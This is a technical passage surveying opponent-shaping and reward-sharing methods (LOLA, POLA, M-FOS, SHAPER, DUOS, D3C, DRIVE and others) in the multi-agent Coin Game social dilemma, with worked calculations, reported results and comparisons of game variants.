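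Predicting Blue's next step would not be enough to achieve this, because Red's gradient in the per-coin model is the same whatever Blue does. The extra term is also zero in that model, because Blue's gradient does not depend on what Red does. Red can influence what Blue learns only if Red's behaviour responds to Blue's, which requires memory.

Suppose Red remembers the previous round and has two separate probabilities of going for a blue coin, one for when Blue held back and one for when Blue was willing to steal. Both start at 0.5, and Blue goes for half of the red coins. If both step sizes are 0.8, as in the earlier example of naive learning, Red's first LOLA update is as follows:

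| Red's probability of going for a blue coin | Start | Change from the naive term | Change from the extra term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Blue held back | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| After Blue was willing to steal | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.36 | 0.96 |

The naive term raises both probabilities equally, because taking blue coins earns Red points in either case. The extra term increases the difference between them, because Red loses 0.75 points per round to Blue's thefts, and Blue will learn to steal less if stealing makes Red more likely to steal back.

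After the update, the gap between the two probabilities is 0.72, well above the 1/3 beyond which Blue does better by holding back. Blue's gradient falls from +0.25 to −0.29, so even a naive Blue now learns to hold back. Red has learned to reciprocate but has not become more generous, since its average probability of going for a blue coin has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. If Blue also uses LOLA and learns the same response, Red also does better by leaving blue coins alone.

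If Red assumed a step size below about 0.22 for Blue, the naive term in the first row would be the larger one, and Red would become more likely to steal even after Blue had held back.

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where they could calculate the update exactly. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. Agents also had a selfish reason to adopt LOLA, because switching to it from naive learning raised an agent's own score from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate version, which assumed that its partner was also using LOLA, did worse against a LOLA agent than the original did.

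### The original Coin Game result

The returns in the Coin Game have no simple formula, so LOLA has to estimate its extra term from sampled games. For each game, it calculates how sensitive each agent's choices were to that agent's own parameters, combines the two results, and weights them by Blue's rewards. LOLA therefore needs access to Blue's parameters and rewards.

With access to each other's policies, pairs of LOLA agents learned to collect coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, while pairs of naive learners ignored colour. When Foerster and colleagues had each agent estimate its partner's policy from the moves it observed, the figure was only about 60%. Both figures come from 10 training runs.

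A pooled share of 80% earns the pair 0.6 points per coin and a share of 60% earns 0.2, so replacing the true parameters with an estimate removed about two thirds of the benefit. Foerster and colleagues explain that an agent cannot recover its partner's exact parameters from the partner's moves, because many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour. The estimate therefore adds noise and bias to the update.

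This result was important at the time because the agents learned some restraint without a shared reward or a programmed rule for retaliation. But the figures are no longer a reliable measure of how well LOLA works, partly because the original code gave every tie to Red.

### POLA: measuring change by behaviour

LOLA has a deeper problem with neural networks that behave the same but have different parameters. Suppose one network multiplies a signal by 2 and then by 3, while another multiplies it by 1 and then by 6. Both output six times the signal. If learning adds 0.1 to the first number in each, the first network's output rises by 0.3 times the signal and the second's by 0.6 times. A rule that measures its steps in parameters can therefore change two agents' behaviour differently, even if they behaved identically before the step.

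Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that this can determine whether LOLA agents cooperate at all. They trained agents on a rescaled version of the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and stored the policies in three different ways. The table shows how likely the agents were to cooperate after a round in which both had cooperated, averaged over 20 runs:

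| How the policy is stored | LOLA | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| One number for each situation | 100% | 100% |
| The same numbers, mixed together by a reversible formula | 0% | 100% |
| A neural network | 41% | 99% |

Their alternative, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. Red looks for a new policy π₁′ that maximises

V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β · D(π₁, π₁′).

Here π₁ is Red's current policy, and π₂′ is the policy Blue would learn in response to π₁′ under a similar penalty for changing its own behaviour. D measures how much Red's probabilities of choosing each move would change, averaged over positions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula depends only on what the agents do, not on how their networks store it. Zhao and colleagues prove that, if the best solution is unique, two agents that behave identically before a POLA update also behave identically after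 it. LOLA is a rough approximation of POLA that measures changes in parameters instead of behaviour.

Solving the formula exactly is usually impossible, so in the Coin Game, Zhao and colleagues approximated each POLA update with 200 small steps for Red, and simulated two learning steps for Blue before each one. Each full update used 600 batches of 2,000 simulated games. A training run took about a day on one graphics processor.

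The POLA experiments used a three-by-three board with one coin at a time, alternating between red and blue. With perfect cooperation, each agent could average at most one third of a point per step. POLA agents came close to this maximum and collected a larger share of own coins than LOLA agents, which quickly learned to take every coin in this implementation. This does not directly contradict the original LOLA result of 80% own coins, since the networks, the length of the games and the method of estimating the update also differed.

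Zhao and colleagues paired the trained agents with a scripted player that always took the shortest path to the coin. The POLA agents became greedy in return and scored close to zero, about the best possible result against such a partner. They had therefore learned to reciprocate rather than cooperate unconditionally. POLA agents that had to estimate their partner's policy cooperated only slightly less than those with direct access to it, a much smaller drop than Foerster and colleagues found with LOLA.

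However, a scripted greedy player is easy to recognise, and the tree search in *Best Response Shaping* found a response to POLA agents that earns more reward than full cooperation.

### M-FOS: steering a partner over many games

LOLA and POLA account for only a short stretch of the partner's future learning. They also assume that the partner is a simpler learner than themselves, which is false when two LOLA or two POLA agents play each other. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* avoids both problems by treating the partner's whole course of learning as one larger game. Each step of the larger game is a complete ordinary game, after which the partner updates its policy, and the agent's score is its total reward across all the ordinary games.

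In the Coin Game, M-FOS uses two connected networks. One moves the agent around the board and forgets what happened when the game ends. The other processes a record of the last game and gives the first network a signal that changes how it plays the next one. Training then works like ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. M-FOS meets a new naive learner.
2. They play 16 games of 16 steps each, and the naive learner updates its policy after every game.
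3. M-FOS adjusts both networks to raise its total score over the series.
4. The process starts again with another naive learner.

M-FOS can therefore discover that giving up points in an early game earns more later, if that changes what its partner learns. It doesn't need the partner's parameters or a formula for how the partner learns. The partner in these experiments used PPO. The average scores were:

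| | Against M-FOS | Against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | 20.56 | 44.26 |
| **Naive learner** | −24.62 | 4.25 |

Over the series, the naive learner picked up more of its own coins when its partner was M-FOS, but it scored about 29 points less than it would have with another naive learner. M-FOS scored 40 points more than a naive learner would have in the same position.

The two agents' combined score was 19.64, compared with 8.50 for two naive learners, so this would look like progress towards cooperation if we considered only the combined score.

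M-FOS's behaviour in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this kind of exploitation can work. It first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating often. It then alternated between defecting outright and playing a strategy close to *extortion*, in which the partner gains a little by cooperating but the extortioner gains more. The naive learner averaged −2.14 per round, although it could have guaranteed at least −2 by always defecting. It did worse because it improved its policy only gradually while M-FOS kept changing the best response.

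M-FOS also exploited LOLA in that game, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. This result weakens the earlier evidence that LOLA was hard to exploit, which came from testing it against only a few learning rules of the same general kind.

Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each in the Coin Game, but they needed a training schedule that started them against naive learners and gradually shifted until they trained only against each other. Without such a schedule, two M-FOS agents would be independent learners in the larger game, and could fail to cooperate for the same reasons as naive learners in the ordinary one.

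In the table, choosing M-FOS gives the higher score against either kind of partner (44.26 rather than 4.25, and 20.56 rather than −24.62). But the exploitative and cooperative agents came from different training, so the table does not show that one trained agent could do well in both situations.

### SHAPER and the limits of the small board

SHAPER, the method in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplifies M-FOS by using a single recurrent network. The network keeps its memory from one game to the next and clears it only when a new partner arrives, so it can respond both to a theft a few steps ago and to changes in its partner's behaviour since the first game. SHAPER trains by *evolution strategies*, which test many slightly altered copies of a network and move its parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

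The comparison in which SHAPER scored 4.63 points a game and its naive partner −3.35 included several other agents. All scores in the table are against a naive learner:

| Agent | Agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| The Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 |
| SHAPER | 4.63 | −3.35 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 |
| M-FOS, trained by reinforcement learning | 0.94 | −0.23 |
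| Naive learner with earlier training | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Naive learner starting at the same time | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The naive learner with earlier training had a head start similar to SHAPER's but earned just 0.70 points, so already knowing how to collect coins does not by itself explain SHAPER's high score. The two M-FOS rows show that the training method also matters. With evolution strategies, M-FOS and its partner both did well, but with reinforcement learning they scored little more than two naive learners.

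SHAPER itself showed little restraint. Before either agent had collected a coin, it took its own colour first only about 15% of the time. This rose to about 25% if its partner had already taken a coin of the partner's own colour. The board in these tests always held one coin of each colour, so a selfish agent with a selective partner would take the partner's coin first.

The naive learner still did badly when the series continued for 5,000 games, averaging −4.84 points to SHAPER's 5.21. These scores add up to almost zero, as they would if both agents ignored colour and SHAPER collected about five more coins per game. The naive learner may therefore have eventually stopped leaving coins to SHAPER, but SHAPER still reached most of them first.

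The Good Shepherd scores highly even though it has no memory and keeps the same policy while its partner learns, which would normally leave it unable to punish theft. The SHAPER paper explains that on this small board, an agent can often tell from the current position what has just happened. If both agents reach a coin together, both collect it, and a replacement sometimes appears on the same square. Two agents and a coin on one square are therefore a strong sign that one of them has just taken a mismatched coin. The paper concludes that this version of the game is a poor test of methods that are supposed to need memory.

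The same method can also help both players. The paper tested SHAPER in a larger grid game where agents gather two kinds of token and then use them to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. SHAPER averaged 22.44 points and its naive partner 21.49, compared with 5.56 each for two naive learners. SHAPER tries to maximise its own score in both games, so whether its partner benefits depends on which policy earns SHAPER the most.

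### LOQA, Advantage Alignment and the Reciprocator

*LOQA* (2024) replaces LOLA's model of the partner's learning step with a simpler assumption that Blue tends to choose the moves it expects to earn the most. Red can then influence Blue by changing how much those moves are worth. For example, if Red is likely to retaliate after a theft, stealing becomes less valuable to Blue. On a three-by-three board, 10 trained LOQA agents cooperated with each other, averaging 0.30 points per step compared with 0.35 for two unconditional cooperators. They were also hard to exploit, averaging −0.05 against a player that always defected, almost the same as POLA's −0.03. Training against copies of themselves and against earlier versions of their policies improved both results, though neither method was essential.

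*Advantage Alignment* works with *advantages*. An agent's advantage at a given step is how much better things went for it than it would normally expect from that position. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, make Red more likely to choose moves that help Blue when their interaction has gone well for Red. In their later paper on climate investment, Duque and colleagues give the formula. For two agents, Red replaces its usual advantage A₁ at step *t* with

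A₁(*t*) + βγ · [sum over earlier steps *k* of γ^(*t*−*k*) A₁(*k*)] · A₂(*t*),

where A₂ is Blue's advantage, β sets the strength of the effect and γ is the discount. Suppose Blue has just left a red coin for Red. The sum in brackets is then likely to be positive, so Red's update favours moves that are good for Blue, such as leaving a blue coin alone. If Blue has just stolen a red coin, the sum is likely to be negative and the update favours moves that hurt Blue. The 2024 paper proves that existing opponent-shaping methods implicitly do the same thing. It reports strong cooperation and resistance to exploitation across several social dilemmas.

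The Reciprocator's extra reward for returning help or harm produces a similar response. In the Coin Game, Zhou and colleagues found that it moved a naive learner towards its own coins more strongly than M-FOS did, with far less training. Both agents ended with positive scores, so the naive learner's restraint did not leave it worse off. Two Reciprocators also learned to collect their own coins, averaging about 8 points per 32 steps, or a quarter of a point per step. One objection is that two agents with an extra reward for reciprocating are no longer playing the original social dilemma. Zhou and colleagues reply that the reward encourages agents to influence each other and does not reward cooperation as such. This does differ from rewarding the joint score, but the agent is still trained to pursue something besides its own coins.

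### The DUOS tournament

The studies above use different boards, game lengths and partners, so their scores are hard to compare. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by running a tournament in which five methods played the Coin Game under the same rules. They entered their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), alongside SHAPER, M-FOS, the Reciprocator and a naive learner using PPO. They left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they had been unable to reproduce those methods' published results in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

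Each pair played 16 games of 16 steps. The table shows the average points per step for the method named at the left. The last column is its average against the four other methods.

| | SHAPER | M-FOS | DUOS | Naive learner | Reciprocator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAPER** | – | 0.032 | 0.127 | 0.534 | 0.643 | 0.334 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.298 | – | 0.097 | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.194 |
| **DUOS** | −0.373 | −0.119 | – | 0.230 | 0.454 | 0.048 |
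| **Naive learner** | −0.754 | −0.447 | −0.216 | – | 0.259 | −0.289 |
| **Reciprocator** | −0.865 | −0.618 | −0.482 | −0.272 | – | −0.559 |

None of these pairs cooperated. The best joint score came from DUOS and the naive learner, whose 0.230 and −0.216 add up to 0.014 points per step. Two selective agents could have earned about 1.4 between them. SHAPER won the tournament by taking points from its partners. The four pairs that included it lost between 0.22 and 0.27 points per step overall, so they must have taken more mismatched coins than own coins.

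The methods also started the tournament with different amounts of experience. SHAPER and M-FOS had already learned to collect coins by training against long series of naive learners, while the naive learner and the Reciprocator had to learn this during the 16 games. This probably explains part of why the Reciprocator came last, especially since its effect on a partner takes longer than 16 games to appear. Removing the Reciprocator from the tournament leaves the order of the other four unchanged.

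DUOS also begins every series with an untrained policy, but it brings a learning rule from earlier training. Lee and colleagues trained a network to produce this rule, rewarding the network for the agent's total score over many series with different partners. The network uses only the agent's own experience and has no access to the partner's parameters or rewards.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the discovered rule steered other learners. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the series with DUOS playing its final policy from the beginning, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The naive learner's cooperation in the first series therefore came from how DUOS changed its policy over time, not from the policy it ended with.

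The Coin Game has too many positions for the same kind of rule, so Lee and colleagues used a more limited one. It distinguishes nine situations, according to whether each agent last took its own coin, took the other agent's coin, or has taken no coin yet in the current game. For each situation, the rule sets a number between −1 and 1 and multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by it. A value of 1 leaves the learning step unchanged, 0 cancels it, and a negative value reverses it. In principle, the rule could have stopped an agent from learning to steal from a partner that had shown restraint.

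After training, all nine numbers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS was in effect the REINFORCE-like independent learner described earlier and did nothing to steer its partner. Lee and colleagues think the form of the rule was too restrictive. DUOS's third place therefore shows how well a plain policy gradient method did among the methods compared, not that the discovered rule can shape opponents in the Coin Game.

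Lee and colleagues also compared methods trained to play with agents using the same method. A self-play version of DUOS averaged 0.075 points per step over the 16 games, compared with 0.073 for M-FOS with its special training schedule and 0.014 for the tournament version of DUOS. The self-play version started close to zero, because its agents had to learn the game from scratch, and overtook M-FOS after the tenth game. M-FOS stayed roughly level throughout.

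The two averages are almost equal, and both are only about a tenth of what two selective agents could each earn. But the self-play version of DUOS had much more training, with 243,200 series of games against itself compared with about 900 for M-FOS. Lee and colleagues also credited both copies of DUOS with the average of their two scores during training, whereas each M-FOS agent trained on its own score alone.

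## Changing the rewards so that the taker feels the loss

Opponent shaping changes how agents learn, but a designer can instead change their rewards and leave the learning rule alone. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *D3C*, using a small two-player game in which neither player's behaviour affects the direction in which the other learns. LOLA's extra term is then zero, as it is in the per-coin model without memory, so LOLA agents end up in the same bad equilibrium as naive learners. *D3C* attributes this result to the game rather than to how the agents learn.

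The simplest change of this kind is summed-reward training, which gives Blue's points the same weight as Red's own in Red's reward. This is more weight than is needed to make taking Blue's coins a net loss for Red.

### How much of the partner's reward is enough

Let *w* be the weight Red gives to Blue's reward, so that Red tries to raise V₁ + *w*V₂. In the per-coin model, going for every blue coin adds 0.25 to Red's average and takes 0.75 from Blue's. Red's gradient is therefore

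0.25 − 0.75*w*,

which is zero when *w* is 1/3. With any higher weight, Red does better by leaving blue coins alone, whatever Blue does, and it needs no memory to learn this.

With a general penalty *p*, the threshold is 1/(1 + *p*). A larger penalty has no effect on a purely selfish taker, but it means that less concern for the owner is enough to stop the taking. If the owner lost 9 points, Red would only have to count Blue's reward at a tenth of its own.

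Two agents can also agree to exchange rewards. Each keeps a share *s* of what it earns and passes the rest to the other. Blue's reward then counts (1 − *s*)/*s* times as much as Red's own, which is 1/3 when *s* is 75%. The table shows the average payoffs per round after the exchange:

| Share each agent keeps | Greedy against selective | Both selective | Both greedy | Selective against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
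| 100% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

At 80% the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 75% an agent gets the same payoff whether it steals or not, and at 70% it does better by not stealing, whether or not its partner steals.

The threshold of one third applies when Blue would have collected the coin if Red had left it, so that Red gains one point by taking it and Blue loses three. If a blue coin instead appears beside Red just before the game ends, and Blue is too far away to reach it, Blue loses only the two-point penalty when Red takes it. Red then gains 1 − 2*w* by taking the coin, and holds back only if *w* is above one half. For an exchange of rewards to prevent this, each agent could keep no more than two thirds of its own reward. More generally, if Blue would have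 collected the coin with probability *h*, the threshold is 1/(2 + *h*).

A weight of 0.4 would therefore stop most thefts but not thefts of stranded coins, even though these also lower the joint score by a point. A weight just above one third may also be hard to learn from. Blue's two-point penalty arrives in the same step as Red's point, but Blue misses the point for collecting the coin only later. An agent that is bad at tracing delayed effects would need a weight closer to one half.

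The scores from the 2017 tournament also give a threshold weight of about one third when the partner is selective. Against a greedy partner, being greedy raised an agent's score by 58 points and lowered its partner's by 107, which raises the threshold to 0.54. But part of that gain came from better defence, so an agent that guarded its own coins well and left its partner's coins alone would again need a weight of only about one third.

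### The self-interest level

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) study the same kind of exchange with any number of agents. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the largest *s* at which every agent prefers to cooperate. For two agents in the per-coin model, it is 75%.

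Willis and colleagues used three environments from the Melting Pot suite, none of which was a coin game. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip a patch bare. In Clean Up, seven agents need a clean river for apples to grow, but cleaning it earns no reward. The third, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by their definition.

The agents first trained on their own rewards, so they started from selfish habits. The share each agent kept then fell in steps, with 9,000 episodes of further training at each one. The estimated self-interest level is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best measured. In Commons Harvest, the total averaged 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%, so the self-interest level lies between 29% and 33%. For Clean Up, it lies between 25%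 and 29%.

These figures look much lower than 75%, but most of the difference comes from the number of agents. An agent that keeps 29% and splits the rest six ways counts its own reward about 2.5 times as much as any one of the others'. A fairer comparison uses this ratio:

| Game | How many times as much an agent may count its own reward as another's |
|---|---|
| Coin Game, per-coin model | 3 |
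| Commons Harvest | 2.5 to 3 |
| Clean Up | 2 to 2.5 |

By this measure, the Coin Game is about as hard as Commons Harvest, or slightly easier. The comparison is loose because the Coin Game's ratio of 3 comes from a calculation, while the other games' ratios come from training runs that started with selfish agents. The tournament's threshold of 0.54 against a greedy partner corresponds to a ratio of 1.8, which would make the Coin Game the hardest of the three.

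Larger groups also make it harder to escape mutual greed. Suppose four agents play, and everyone who goes for a coin has the same chance of getting it. If the other three are selective, they still lose three times what Red gains by going for another agent's coin, and each agent can keep half of its reward. If the others are all greedy, a coin that Red leaves for its owner often goes to a third agent instead. If Red goes for it too, Red gains 0.25 points on average and the others together lose only 0.42. Each agent would then have to give away about 64% of its reward for Red to prefer holding back.

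### D3C: agents that adjust the mixture themselves

In D3C, the agents find the weights during training. Each agent controls how much of its reward counts towards its own training and how much towards its partner's. The two shares always add up to one, so the mixing changes who learns from a reward but not the total reward.

If Red keeps a share *a* of its reward and Blue keeps *b*, Red trains on *a* times its own reward plus (1 − *b*) times Blue's. In the per-coin model, Red becomes selective when 3(1 − *b*) is greater than *a*. Gemp and colleagues normally started both shares at 0.99, so at first the agents were almost entirely selfish. Each agent then repeats four steps:

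1. It changes its division slightly at random and keeps the new one for a random number of training steps.
2. It tells the other agent its rewards and trains its policy on the mixture.
3. It compares its average return with that of the previous trial.
4. If the return has fallen, it shifts its division in the opposite direction to the random change. Otherwise it leaves the division alone.

Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy. Calculating that ratio for a whole game is usually impossible because it requires finding both the best joint outcome and the worst equilibrium. Their agents instead estimate an upper limit on the ratio for the short period between one learning step and the next. The estimate stays at its minimum of 1 while every agent is improving, and rises when an agent's return falls.

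If two naive learners start out selective in the per-coin model, their returns fall as both become greedier. A D3C agent would respond to that fall by trying a different division of the rewards. Once both agents are fully greedy, their returns stop falling, so the rule probably works best if it takes effect before then.

Gemp and colleagues tested D3C on a five-by-five board with games of 500 steps. They chose the method's settings using five training runs, then evaluated it on ten separate runs. In those ten, the agents' total return approached that of agents trained on the summed reward, which was the best possible baseline.

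The cooperation was not steady, however. In a run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins, and then learned to cooperate again. While they were taking each other's coins, both agents gave much more weight to their own rewards. Similar swings occurred with various settings of the method.

This may happen because a small shift in the weights across the threshold reverses the direction in which the policies learn, and the agents keep changing their weights at random. The Coin Game was also the only experiment in which Gemp and colleagues penalized agents for moving away from selfish weights. The penalty was very small, but it would have pulled the agents toward the relapse. An average over ten runs can hide these swings if they happen at different times.

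### DRIVE: incentives that follow the size of the rewards

Altmann and colleagues adjust the rewards after every step of the game. Their method, DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), works as follows for two agents:

1. An agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected, counting both the reward and the prospects from the new position. If so, it sends its reward to the other agent.
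2. The other agent subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the difference to its reward, and the other agent subtracts it from its own.

Suppose Red takes a blue coin when both agents' averages are close to zero, as they are if most steps pass without a pickup. Red sends a 1. Blue replies with 0 − 1 = −1. Red's reward drops from 1 to 0, and Blue's rises from −2 to −1. The same calculation gives Red's reward for every kind of pickup:

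| Event | Red's original reward | Red's reward after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes a red coin | +1 | 0 |
| Blue takes a red coin | −2 | −1 |
| Red takes a blue coin | +1 | 0 |
| Blue takes a blue coin | 0 | +1 |

Red no longer gains directly from picking up a coin. But it does better by taking a red coin than by letting Blue have it (0 instead of −1), and better by leaving a blue coin to Blue than by taking it (+1 instead of 0). A selective policy is therefore best for Red. If Blue would never have reached a blue coin, Red gets 0 whether or not it takes the coin, so the exchange doesn't discourage Red from taking it.

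Altmann and colleagues prove a stronger result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player keeps exploiting the other, the exchange swaps their payoffs, which makes cooperation the better choice against any partner. The swap is exact because an exploited player in that game gets the same reward every round, but it is inexact in the Coin Game, where rewards come in bursts.

Earlier methods used incentives of a fixed size. Phan, Sommer and colleagues describe one such method, MATE, in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends the others a token worth a fixed number of points. If a recipient, counting the token, is also doing at least as well as expected, it sends a token back. If not, it sends back a penalty of the same size.

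In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE makes cooperation the better choice if the token is worth at least P − S and at least a third of T − R. In the per-coin model, the minimum is 0.25 points. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the dilemma unchanged but raise the minimum to 2.5 points, so a one-point token would be too small. DRIVE avoids this problem because the differences its agents exchange scale with the rewards.

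A token can also be too large. Phan and colleagues tested tokens worth 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 points in a Coin Game with four agents, and cooperation was clearly best at 1. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to move elsewhere and then collected the coins itself. Shrinking the game's rewards has the same effect as making the token larger.

Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards during training in four ways. One schedule raised them steadily to five times their original size, and another raised them in steps, starting at ten times. A third let them decay to less than 2% of their original size, by which point a one-point token was worth more than 50 original points. The last made them oscillate while shrinking.

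With unchanged rewards, DRIVE and MATE reached the highest own-coin shares with both two and four agents, and DRIVE was slightly ahead with four. When the rewards changed, MATE's share fell considerably in both the two-agent and four-agent versions, in some cases below that of naive learners. The first three schedules had little effect on DRIVE. Under the oscillating schedule, its share dipped whenever the rewards came close to zero, because all outcomes were then worth almost the same, but it recovered each time. LIO, in which agents learn how much reward to give each other, maintained its performance with four agents but got worse with two.

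These results are good evidence that fixed payments are fragile and DRIVE's are not, at least when the scale changes for everyone at once. DRIVE's lead over POLA is less certain, because Altmann and colleagues took POLA's results from the original paper instead of running POLA in their own version of the game. For the Coin Game, they also report only the own-coin share, so readers can't tell whether one agent collected most of the coins.

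### Can others exploit these agents?

Zhao and colleagues did not compare POLA with methods that change the learning objective because, they argued, such methods can produce agents that cooperate unconditionally, which is usually a bad policy for an agent that may meet a defector. An agent that always gives its partner's reward a weight of more than a third leaves mismatched coins alone even while its partner steals from it. In the per-coin model, it then averages −0.25 points a round. Giving its partner's reward more weight would not raise that average, but taking every coin too would raise it to zero.

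D3C offers some protection, because Blue controls how much of its own reward enters Red's training. If Blue shares nothing, Red has no reason to hold back and stays greedy. But Blue can also use sharing to get Red to hold back. If Blue passes on slightly more than a third of its reward and Red passes on nothing, Red learns to be selective while Blue stays greedy. If Red actually receives the shared reward, it at least breaks even, since a third of Blue's 0.75 points covers Red's loss of 0.25. If the shares only affect training, Red isn't compensated.

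DRIVE agents are probably easier to exploit. Their policies used only the most recent step as input, so they could hardly remember a theft or retaliate for it. If training stopped and a greedy agent replaced the partner, a selective DRIVE agent would most likely keep leaving coins for it. A thief can also avoid the exchange during training. If Blue steals a coin and doesn't report its reward, it keeps the full point. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on self-reported rewards can punish an agent that always defects and never reports. In Phan and colleagues' experiments with MATE, one rule-breaker among four agents reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than naive learners.

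Designers who control all the agents can accept this weakness, because they can ensure that no agent steals or misreports. Altmann and colleagues describe their method as "standard reward-design practice" that makes cooperation individually rational without waiting for agents to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Such designers could also reward every agent for the group's total, which already works in the two-player Coin Game. The case for smaller weights is stronger in larger groups, where an agent trained on the total has trouble telling what it contributed. Willis and colleagues got their best results in Commons Harvest and Clean Up when agents kept as much of their own reward as the self-interest level allowed, rather than sharing everything equally.

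If the agents have different owners, the owners can still exchange rewards by contract. Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could trade shares of their profits, so that each would lose money when another's catch declined. In the Coin Game, two owners who each kept 70% of their own agent's reward and traded the rest would both prefer selective agents, and a selective agent that met a thief would still average 0.05 points. But the owners would need a way to verify each other's rewards and enforce the payments. An owner would also still need an agent that can retaliate in case the other owner refused to sign.

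## Versions of the game and how far results carry over

Most researchers who use the Coin Game keep its payoffs but change the rules for the board and the coins. These rules affect how much an agent gains by stealing, how soon its partner can retaliate and what counts as a high score.

| Version | Board | Coins on the board | Next coin | If both agents arrive together | Length of a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
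| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5×5 | at most one | random colour, after about ten steps | – | 500 steps on average |
| Foerster and colleagues | – | one | at once | both collect (rules), Red collects (code) | over 50 steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3×3 | one | at once, in the other colour | both collect | 50 steps |
| Gemp and colleagues | 5×5 | varies | at random times | – | 500 steps |
| *JaxMARL* | edges wrap around | one of each colour | at once, in the same colour | both collect | fixed |
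| Lee and colleagues | 3×3, edges wrap around | one of each colour | at once, in the same colour | both collect | 16 steps |

Versions of the game often spread along with code. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, the SHAPER paper, switched from the five-by-five board to the three-by-three one because the M-FOS experiments had used the smaller board. Lee and colleagues then took their version from SHAPER's code.

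### One coin at a time

When the board holds only one coin, an agent that leaves a mismatched coin alone also delays the next one. On a three-by-three board with wrap-around edges, the delay is very short. Every square is at most two steps away, so waiting for the other agent to take the coin adds at most one step.

A coin on such a board is on average 1.5 steps from its owner, assuming it never appears under the owner. If the colours alternate, each selective agent scores a point every three steps, which matches the maximum of 1/3 per step that Zhao and colleagues give for their version. Together the pair earns 2/3 of a point per step, so if an agent steals a coin to save one step, the pair gains 2/3 of a point from the saved step but loses 2 points from the theft.

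In Zhao and colleagues' version, the next coin is always red after either player takes a blue one. Stealing a blue coin therefore lets Red get its own next coin slightly sooner, but doesn't give it an extra red coin.

The alternating colours have a larger effect in the other direction, because Blue can retaliate on the very next coin. With random colours, the first red coin after a theft is on average the second coin to appear. In the per-coin model with Grim Trigger, alternating colours lower the discount per coin that is needed to stop Red from going for a blue coin it can see:

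| Blue retaliates against | Random colours | Alternating colours |
|---|---|---|
| any attempt | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| successful thefts only | 2/3 | 0.56 |

To see where the 1/3 comes from, suppose Red goes for a blue coin and gains 0.5 on average. Both agents are greedy from then on. Red's average falls by 1.5 on every red coin, from 1 to −0.5, and rises by 0.5 on every blue one. With a discount of γ per coin, the threat works if

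1.5γ − 0.5γ² + 1.5γ³ − 0.5γ⁴ + … ≥ 0.5,

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3.

Zhao and colleagues' discount of 0.96 per step comes to about 0.94 per coin, far above all four thresholds, so restraint could be an equilibrium on their board with either colour rule. The more practical difference is that the first chance to retaliate comes about a step and a half after a theft on their board, compared with roughly 26 steps under the 2017 rules. A short delay probably makes it easier for a learning method to connect retaliation with the theft, so POLA's success on this board is weaker evidence that it would succeed on the original one. However, the short delay was not enough by itself, since LOLA agents learned to take every coin on the same board.

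In Gemp and colleagues' version, leaving a coin for its owner doesn't delay the next one at all, because coins appear at random times whether or not an agent has picked up the last one. They give the probability of a new coin as 0.005 per step. If this applies to the whole board, only a handful of coins appear in a 500-step game. If it applies to each of the 25 squares, 60 or more appear. Anyone rebuilding the game would need to know which is meant, because agents learn much more slowly when coins are rare.

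### One coin of each colour

In the two-coin version, Red always has a red coin to go for. Stealing a blue one therefore takes time that Red could have spent collecting its own.

Under the rules that Lee and colleagues describe, a new coin appears on any of the nine squares with equal probability, and an agent may stand still to collect a coin that appears under it. Collecting a coin takes one step in five of the nine cases and two steps in the other four, or 1.44 steps on average, so a selective agent can score about 0.69 points per step.

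If Red instead heads for the closer coin, and we assume both coins are newly placed, it needs about 1.2 steps per coin and scores about 0.83, an improvement of a fifth. In the per-coin model, turning greedy against a selective partner raises an agent's score by half, from 0.5 to 0.75. The incentive to steal is therefore smaller in the two-coin version.

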